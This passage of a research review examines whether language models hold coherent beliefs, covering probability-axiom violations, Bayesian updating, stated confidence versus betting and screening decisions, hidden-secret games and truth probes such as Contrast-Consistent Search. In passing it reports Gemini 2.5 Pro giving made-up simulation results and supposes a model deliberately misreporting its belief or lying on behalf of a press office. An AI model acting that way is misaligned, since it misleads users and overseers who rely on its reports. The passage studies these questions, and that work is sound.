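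### How much of the incoherence is noise

Other experiments suggest that noise is not the main cause of these violations. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured this noise by repeating identical requests to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For 160 items, each with three possible labels, Jev gave the probability that a label applied and the probability that it did not. These two probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what Jev's noise would produce. Most of the error came from a tendency to rate single labels too highly, and Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14.

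The same study shows how much the results depend on how a probability is read. Li and colleagues read Qwen3.8-27B's credences both from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and from the percentages it stated. By token probability, a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average, and the model answered no to both in 196 of 480 pairs. By stated percentage, they summed to 1.05. Because the two methods err in opposite directions, they can't both measure the model's credences accurately, so some of the incoherence comes from the measurement method.

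In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a much larger test with 15 models. They showed each model 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "the return is in one of the two middle ranges". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. A computer then searched for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. This profit equals the smallest margin within which every probability can be adjusted to make the whole set coherent.

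The average was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 0.199, or nearly 20 points, for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to forecast better. 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so its errors were mostly not random.

One example suggests that such errors come from miscounting. A model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the two middle ranges, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. To four decimal places, these three answers are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model probably counted the 60 returns on display and miscounted by two. Adding the correct counts to the prompt did reduce GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model had no information about the stock before the conversation began, so the incoherence comes from confusion rather than a conflict between stored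 beliefs.

### Adjusting later numbers to earlier ones

When a model answers related questions in one conversation, it may simply be fitting each new number to those already in the conversation. If it has just written 0.50 for a Democrat, it can get a coherent answer for everyone else by subtracting from 1. It can copy the earlier number for an equivalent description and write a smaller one for a stricter threshold.

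The design of the experiment supports this explanation. The first question in a shared conversation comes with the same text as in a separate one, so the first answer has the same distribution in both, and only later answers can change. Suppose Gemini reliably gives 50% to a Democrat and 55% to a non-Democrat in separate conversations. If we ask about the Democrat first in a shared conversation, Gemini must then give the non-Democrat 50% to be coherent. If we ask about the non-Democrat first, it must then give the Democrat 45%. Both conversations are coherent, but the Democrat's chances differ by 5 points between them. Coherence within a conversation therefore can't show that Gemini has the same belief in each conversation.

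Results from the other studies also fit. When Li and colleagues sent Jev ten related questions in one request, its error stayed at 0.064. Jev's design is secret, but it does not write text, so it may produce each answer without access to the others. GPT-OSS-120B writes text and can reason before it replies, and its incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all 14 events at once. It could have chosen probabilities for the four ranges and then added them up.

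Even irrelevant numbers in the prompt can affect answers. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Adding a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% had one of the largest effects. If every answer moves towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will sum to more than 1. However, a remark about having had coffee also increased incoherence, so some of the increase may be due to distraction.

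Kang's technique of writing the first answer into the conversation would give a more direct test. If a model assigns a Democrat a probability of 50% in fresh conversations, we could insert 80% as its earlier answer in a new one and then ask for the probability of a non-Democrat. A reply of 20% would mean the model was fitting its answer to the visible number. A reply near 50%, or a correction of the 80%, would be evidence of a credence that does not depend on the conversation.

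The two explanations are compatible, since one accounts for disagreement between answers from separate conversations and the other for agreement between answers in the same conversation. But a model could have a common representation and express it badly, for example because of a bias towards answering yes, so disagreement between conversations does not prove that the representation is missing.

### Updating on evidence

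Coherent credences should also change in the right way when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says how:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true)

Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins whose measurements followed distributions given in the prompt. In one example, four proteins started out equally likely, and the observed value was about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, the next most likely protein. The correct probabilities were 0.967 for Xylocorein, 0.033 for Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but when allowed to reason, it worked through the formula and gave exactly the right answer.

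A harder version of the problem had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and reported made-up results. It assigned a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When it could run code, it assigned 0.266.

Reasoning and code therefore correct calculation errors within a conversation, but they do not make a model's answers consistent across separate conversations, since Gemini and Gemma were both reasoning when they gave incoherent forecasts. The protein test also provides little evidence about existing beliefs, because the proteins were fictional and the prompt contained all the relevant numbers.

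A second test used the models' own judgments. In games of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues asked how likely each answer would be for each animal, multiplied the results, and compared the product with the model's direct judgment of how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. Without reasoning, the two diverged after a few questions, but with reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten. Filbry and colleagues describe a similar method in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which obtained a model's own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiplied them, and measured how far its stated conclusions were from the product.

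Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities instead. One example concerns a speaker whose favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". For each pair of options c₁ and c₂ and each piece of evidence x, they calculated

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

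observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. All the models were trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

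A high correlation does not mean that the updates are the right size. A model that always moved half as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. Every model moved too little, and the larger Qwen model's observed updates rose only 0.48 for each unit of expected update. The correlation still bears on whether the models have a common representation, because the three kinds of probability came from separate contexts, and we would expect a correlation near zero if nothing connected them. The models seem to have some shared knowledge that shapes their answers across contexts without making those answers fully coherent.

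### Drift when a model reads its own answers

A model's own answer is not new evidence about the question, so seeing it should not change a settled credence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a weaker requirement, the martingale property. If a model now gives option A a probability of 0.6, seeing its next answer may raise or lower that probability, but the average probability over all possible next answers must stay at 0.6.

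Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They drifted much less when the prompt already included five answers that the model had given when asked in the usual way. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a coherent "true" belief state that it can't access immediately.

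Their accuracy figures make it hard to accept that the settled distribution is the model's true belief. On a test of common sense, the model's direct answers were right 78% of the time, but its most frequent answer in a long sequence was right only 50% of the time. With five ordinary answers in the prompt, it scored 78% again. We would not expect a true belief to be so much less accurate than the first reply. The instructions included a made-up sequence of varied letters to show the format, which may have encouraged varied answers.

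A process can also settle on a value without an underlying belief that determines it. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and we repeatedly draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls satisfies the martingale property exactly and settles at a stable value, but that value depends largely on the early draws and isn't determined by the urn's starting contents. A model that tends to repeat its earlier answers could settle in the same way.

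### Training a model to be coherent

Ordinary training on text can produce credences that differ between contexts, even if the model learns perfectly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this with an example of two authors who write equally often. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. Suppose 70% of the first author's texts are formal and 70% of the second's are informal. A perfect predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. If a ticket pays $1 when the claim is true, we can buy it from the predictor for 30 cents in the informal context and sell it back for 70 cents in the formal one, making 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

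Both predictions are correct as predictions of text. The style is good evidence about who is writing, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. A larger model or more data would not remove the difference between the predictions, because text prediction never involves comparing the same claim in two contexts. The style of a press office could also change a model's answer about the poverty rate without any intent to deceive.

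Dragonevskiy found such differences when he put the same claims to small models as Russian yes-or-no questions and as English true-or-false questions. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the average guaranteed profit was 6.4 cents per dollar staked. The same model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but not about mountain heights or river lengths, which suggests that the differences arise where the model is uncertain.

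He then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from it. The typical incoherence between a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs failed. In those runs, the models became coherent either by giving every claim a credence of about 0.5 or by adopting extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Saturation has a similar effect, since a model that is always certain can be coherent without being right.

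Adding a reward for accuracy on known facts mostly solved this. Over ten runs, incoherence about negations fell to 0.0015, and the profit from differences between the two languages fell from 9.7 cents per dollar to 4.1. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained on the facts alone. The reward without the betting penalty did not reduce the differences between languages.

### A belief already there, or one built on the spot

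If two incoherent answers are noisy readings of one belief, combining them should give a better estimate of that belief, and a more accurate answer when the model knows something about the subject. Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model by moving its credences to the nearest coherent values. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% for claims and their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% for different versions of the same claim. Only the first result is what we would expect if both answers came from a common belief. But accuracy was so close to chance that the model may have known little about these claims.

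Training can also create beliefs that the original model showed no sign of having. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer from earlier choices. The original model matched an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations about one time in three, as random guessing would. A copy trained on those recommendations matched them 84% of the time, and a copy trained on the users' actual choices matched them 69% of the time.

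Probes found estimates of the user's preferences in the activations of both trained models but not in those of the original. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced these estimates in the model trained on the Bayesian assistant, its recommendations usually changed as the new estimates implied, which is fairly good evidence that the model uses them. The original model may have had some trace of these estimates, since a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form. But information about the user's preferences comes only from the conversation, so training gave the model a way to form beliefs about a new user rather than access to a belief it already held.

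For beliefs about the world, we would need to compare a model's answers before and after the repair, in fresh conversations and with the questions in both orders. If Gemini gave 48% for a Democrat under every wording after the repair, we could check whether its earlier answers were scattered around that figure. If so, the repair probably removed noise from an existing belief. If the new figure depended on the training method or the order of the questions, the repair probably created it.

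As a more practical solution, Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems that do research carry an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. This could make their answers agree, much as writing down the object in a game of twenty questions keeps the answerer from changing it. The single belief state would then be in the record, where a researcher could read it without eliciting it from the model.

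## Whether one inferred belief predicts a model's decisions

A model whose stated probabilities violate the probability axioms could still have a belief that it expresses badly. If so, we should be able to infer the belief from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. Smolin and Wilder tried this with nine models, and their results are the strongest behavioural evidence that a single belief underlies a model's answers to a question.

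### Sixteen requests about the same case

The questions came from three domains. In the first, the question was whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, given what one of the other players could see. In the third, it was whether people in one condition of a social science experiment gave a higher average response than people in another. A case is one patient, one suspected player or one pair of conditions, and each domain had 500 cases.

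For every case, Smolin and Wilder made 16 requests, each in its own conversation:

| Type of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a probability | 3 | Give the probability that this patient has kidney disease |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
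| Decision with unequal costs | 4 | Missing the disease costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient |

The last three examples are equivalent for anyone who maximizes the expected result, because yes is the better answer in each when the probability of disease is above 20%. The other versions used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%, with matching bets and costs.

### The latent-variable model

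As before, z is the model's hidden degree of belief that the answer is yes, with one value for each case. For each decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that the log odds of choosing yes rise in a straight line with the log odds of z:

logit P(yes to decision j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(z) means log[z / (1 − z)]. The slope βⱼ sets how sharply the choice responds to the belief, and αⱼ and βⱼ together set the switching point, the value of z at which the model chooses yes half the time. If the switching point is 20% and the slope is 3, the model says yes about 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 83% of the time when z is 0.3. With a slope of 10, these figures become about 0.03% and 99.5%, so the model nearly follows a strict cutoff.

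The stated probability follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for random numbers between 0 and 1:

stated probability | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The reports average z, and a larger φ means less scatter. When z is 0.3 and φ is 50, for example, typical reports fall within about 6 percentage points of 30%. This equation also fixes the scale of z. If a model always stated probabilities that were too high, the inferred z would be too high as well, and the switching points would move up to match. A good fit therefore can't show that the stated probabilities are on the right scale.

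Smolin and Wilder estimated the α's, β's and φ from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

### How well the predictions did

One measure of success was concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same request. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

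Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one made almost no difference to predictions of models' decisions. If a model's bets had followed one belief and its screening decisions another, we would have expected the second number to improve those predictions.

A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of request that had played no part in the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the decisions with a stated threshold, payoff or cost ratio, and entered the threshold τⱼ that each request implied:

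logit P(yes | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

They could then fit the equation to the thresholds and costs, for example, and predict the bets, or fit it to two domains and predict the third. For the most capable models, the predicted rankings stayed close to perfect even when both the kind of request and the domain were new, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. This is hard to explain if the model handles each wording separately.

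The result is also encouraging for the simplest method of elicitation, which is to ask the model for a probability. In the best models, a single stated probability kept over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers gave. For example, if those answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86.

The switching points help explain why a model might give an event a 60% probability but turn down a favourable bet on it. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on equivalent costs. Their bets still followed the inferred belief, but with a different cutoff, possibly because of something like risk aversion. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

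### What one number per case leaves open

This experiment can't detect contextuality, because each conversation contained only one answer. The correlations that z explains are across cases, in that a model tends to screen the patients to whom it gives a high probability.

The fit also does not show that credences in different propositions are consistent with one another. In one of the Werewolf games, the model sees the game as Alex, who is not a werewolf, and two of the other six surviving players are werewolves. Coherent probabilities that each of those six is a werewolf must sum to 2. If the model gave each of them 0.5, the sum would be 3, but a separate z of 0.5 for each player could still predict its votes and bets well. A model could therefore do well here and fail the tests of the probability axioms.

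The cases also put most of the relevant information in the prompt. Every conversation about a patient included the same age, sex and medical history, so the model could make a new estimate each time and still reach similar answers. The conversations may share a way of reading patient profiles rather than a stored belief about the patient. For a question like the US poverty rate in 2020, any agreement between conversations would have to come from information in the weights. None of the 16 requests gave the model a reason to lie, so we can't tell from the fit whether z would predict what a model says to a journalist when it works for a press office.

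### Does the stated probability leave anything out?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests the stated probability itself, without inferring a belief from many answers. Its first condition, sufficiency, is the one from earlier: once we know the stated probability, the decision should add no information about the true outcome. If θ is the outcome, p the stated probability and a the action,

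P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p)

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If 20 of those 40 have it, compared with 10 of the other 60, the stated probability was right on average, but the diagnoses contained information about individual patients that the probability did not.

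The experiment covered four diagnosis tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and they could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5–6% for the others. In several combinations, adding the decision made no measurable difference.

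A model with a single belief would also fail this test if it reported that belief noisily. If its credences for two patients are 0.26 and 0.34, it may round both to 0.3, then diagnose the second patient more often. The decision adds information because it is another reading of the same belief. Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation: once they accounted for the belief inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models contained little further information about the outcome. A single number can therefore capture nearly all the information about the outcome in these models' decisions, even if a single report does not convey that number perfectly.

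The second condition is that choices should move with the stated probability. As p rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better when the patient has the disease. The test does not assume which actions those are or how much the model values them. Let qₐ(p) be the probability of action a, and let dₐ be how much better that action is when the disease is present than when it is absent. The test looks for any set of values dₐ, not all equal, for which

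Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ

never falls as p rises. In nine of the 16 combinations, it rose clearly throughout. Six more were consistent with it staying level in places, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated the condition.

Without assumptions about the model's preferences, this kind of test can establish at most that the two conditions hold. Data that meet both are indistinguishable from the behaviour of some nearly rational agent who holds the stated belief. But a model could meet both while deliberately misreporting its belief, and a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the sufficiency test.

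### Bets against stated confidence

Some experiments found much larger mismatches. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) began with a market on a fair coin. If the market puts heads at 25%, heads is underpriced, so it is the best bet. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, which shows they understood the task.

The models then bet on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In one conversation, Pal and colleagues measured a model's confidence from its words or its token probabilities. In another, they showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side implied by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the opposite side in a majority of bets. Each model's choices were stable, with a correlation of about 90% between two versions of the task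 that had different goals.

This result is hard to interpret because the market price is itself evidence about the outcome. A model that states 80% and then sees a price of 60% may reasonably lower its estimate. If its new estimate is 70%, it should still bet on yes, so a partial adjustment does not explain bets on the wrong side. If it adopts the market's 60%, neither side has a positive expected return, and we can learn little from its choice. A simpler possibility is that the models sometimes bet on whatever seemed likely, without comparing their estimate with the price. A model that states 80% would then bet on yes even at a price of 90%, when it should bet on no. The coin task gave the models the true probability, but here they had to supply their own.

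The two studies also measure different things and test different models. Suppose a model always bets as if its credence were 10 points below the probability it states. Its stated probabilities would predict its bets perfectly, so it would score well on concordance. But if it states 60% and the price is 55%, it bets as if it believed 50% and chooses the wrong side given its stated probability. Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the highest scores in Smolin and Wilder's experiment came from newer, more capable models.

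Decisions other than bets also depart from stated confidence. Pal and colleagues let models search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but in some combinations of model and measurement method, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering questions even when the penalty for an error was high. They would have scored much better if they had declined whenever their stated confidence was too low. Their confidence was informative, but a strong tendency to answer seems to have overridden it.

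Pal and colleagues suggest that confidence and action may differ because elicitation methods measure confidence badly, or because the models have no fixed internal confidence to act on. They think both explanations are probably partly right. A third possible explanation is that the model has a belief but can't apply the payoffs to it, which is easier to test when the belief and the decision are in the same reply.

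Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with six small models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one case, the model had to decide whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the model should offer support if the probability of a dropout is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Reasoning step by step reduced this to 5–8% for three of the larger models, so most of the errors those three made without reasoning were probably calculation errors.

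However, the stated probabilities also changed when payoffs appeared in the prompt. When the models answered without reasoning, the probabilities moved by 0.16–0.24 more than sampling noise would explain. Payoffs are not evidence about whether a student will drop out, so they should not change a settled credence. Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to repeat the probability they had given before seeing the payoffs and to choose the action it implied. In the version without reasoning, this reduced the change to 0.02–0.12. After training, the change was two to three times as large on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones.

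### How much of the belief comes from the reasoning

A model's reasoning before it answers differs from one attempt to the next. To measure how much this affects the probabilities a model gives, Smolin and Wilder first had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about cases without asking them for a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning from each model for each of 30 cases in each domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. This gave 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

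About half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. If the probabilities for a patient had a standard deviation of 10 points overall, it would be about 7 with the reasoning held fixed.

In a second version, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 requests. They then inferred a belief from the answers that followed one piece of reasoning and used it to predict the answers that followed another. These predictions were usually useful, but predictions of answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were generally better, sometimes by a lot. The weights and the case narrow down what the model will conclude, and the reasoning then determines much of what they leave open.

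This is compatible with a single belief in each conversation, since people can also reach different conclusions when they rethink a problem from scratch. But if a model makes a suspicious statement after long reasoning, asking the same question in a separate conversation only shows what the model tends to conclude, which may differ from what it concluded this time. Asking in a copy of the original conversation would be more informative. Even then, the model might choose a probability to match phrases in the visible reasoning, such as "fairly likely", just as it can choose one to match earlier numbers.

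Activations provide some evidence that the candidate answers represented during a model's reasoning affect its final answer. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as one that attributes to the BBC the claim that the capital of France is New York, then asks for the capital. It measured how easily "Paris" and "New York" could be decoded from the activations while the model reasoned. The candidate that was easier to decode tended to become the final answer, and amplifying a candidate steered the answer to it in 67–85% of cases. However, a candidate can be easy to decode just because the model is writing about it, so the measure is closer to a leaning towards an answer than to a credence.

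### A secret that changes during the game

In the game of twenty questions, Shanahan and colleagues noted that a model may never settle on an object. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured how often this happens. They gave a model ten numbers or ten objects, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model ask yes-or-no questions. After every turn, they made a copy of the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that the main game continued undisturbed. These are the results for models that did not reason before answering:

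| Model | Turns on which the chosen number changed | Turns on which the chosen object changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

The secret changed at least once in almost every game. The temperature was zero, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Yet GPT-4o never contradicted its earlier answers in either version of the game.

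*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a theorem. Suppose a model's reply depends only on the visible conversation, which so far fits two possible secret words, "cat" and "car". If the player guesses the letter T, the correct reply is yes for "cat" and no for "car". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to say yes whichever word it "chose", and it cannot reliably answer correctly in both.

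The theorem has an exception that matters for beliefs. If a model always chose the same secret word, or chose one by a fixed rule such as taking the third item on a list, it could work out the word again on every turn from its weights and the opening message. The models in the drift study could have done this at temperature zero but did not do so reliably.

To test whether a model had a fixed secret, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of it. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the secret. In the others, they named five candidates that fitted the answers so far and asked whether each was the secret. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the rest. In Hangman and a similar game about medical diagnoses, four open-weight models passed between 2% and 26% of the time. When models could keep private notes between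 turns, the largest model's pass rate in Hangman reached 100%, but one smaller model still passed no more than 20% of the diagnosis games.

We can infer little from these failures about a model's beliefs about the world, since the weights contain information about facts but not about a randomly chosen word. A belief that a model forms by reasoning during a conversation falls between these two cases. Baldelli and colleagues note that standard chat interfaces discard the hidden reasoning after each turn. If the conclusion does not appear in the visible reply, the model has to work it out again on the next turn and may reach a different one.

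## Whether a model's activations mark truth the same way in every context

A model that has a single belief but expresses it badly may still represent that belief clearly in its activations. A researcher could then train a probe in one context and use it in others, but only if the activations mark truth the same way in every context.

### What a truth direction is

In Llama 3.1 8B, a token's activation at each layer consists of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

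p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the activation at the last token of statement x, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). Training adjusts θ and b until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. Each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and θ gives a direction in that space. Moving a point in that direction raises its score. When the same direction separates true from false statements on many topics, researchers call it a truth direction. A simpler way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

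Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that such directions come from the model rather than from the probe. They measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe all scored 1.0 with the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B, but only between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights.

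A probe could also succeed by picking up on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this for Marks and Tegmark's 2023 results. Their probes, trained on statements about cities, were right 96% and 99% of the time on negated statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording was right 50% of the time. The exception was a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The wording classifier was wrong every time, presumably because changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the truth of a statement about the same two numbers. The probe was right 7% of the time on Llama 2 13B and 55% on the 70B version, so on the smaller model it may have relied on something close to wording.

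### Contrast-Consistent Search

These probes need statements with known truth values, but safety researchers would most like to use them on claims that people can't check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It writes each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, it subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions. It then trains a linear probe to minimize the average of this loss:

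L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

These are some values of the loss for a single question:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The consistency term is zero only if the two scores sum to 1, the rule that Gemini's forecasts about Taiwan broke. CCS therefore trains the probe to be coherent in this way, so coherent scores are not evidence that the model's own credences are coherent. The confidence term stops the probe from giving everything 0.5, but as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, it also rewards the probe for turning 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's credence is. At best, the probe shows which answer the model favours.

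Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own token probabilities and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model's activations still contained information about truth despite the misleading examples. But Burns and colleagues normally trained and tested each probe on the same kinds of prompt, so the result doesn't necessarily show that this information stayed in the same direction.

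### Coherent features other than truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, using plain statements and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time. (Accuracy can't fall below 50%, because the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers pick the better labelling.) In the last layer, one probe gave an average score of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to negated ones, although only about half of each group were true. It had learned to detect negation, even though subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this.

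Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this problem is general. Any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can be scored as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe that gives h to x⁺ and 1 − h to x⁻ has a loss of exactly zero, because the two scores sum to 1 and one of them is 0. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

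In one experiment, researchers asked models whether film reviews were positive and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS's accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly instead. In another version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

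The task in a third experiment was to identify the topic of a text. In the examples, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but she gave no opinion on the text to be classified. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answers she would have given about companies but did well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that, when the prompt states Alice's opinion, the probes may detect only whether her word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one at the end, and not a representation of her beliefs. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right answer and CCS picked out something else. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent difference may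 not be knowledge.

Adding more rules of logic would exclude some of these features, but not one that represents the beliefs of a coherent simulated character. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups because this helps predict text.

### Negation, logic and question answering

A probe trained with labels can also fail to find truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on other topics and tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81–83% of the time, but on negated versions of such facts their accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. They often scored a negated statement as if the "not" were missing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

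Bao and colleagues replied that the inconsistency may lie in the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations about the same topic, counting any score above 0.5 as a success:

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
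| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

A score just above 0.5 is a low bar, but the trend suggests that more capable models mark truth more consistently. The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on layers 4 to 10 separated simple affirmative statements almost perfectly but got nearly every negated one backwards, while probes on middle layers worked on both. This problem with early layers probably does not explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

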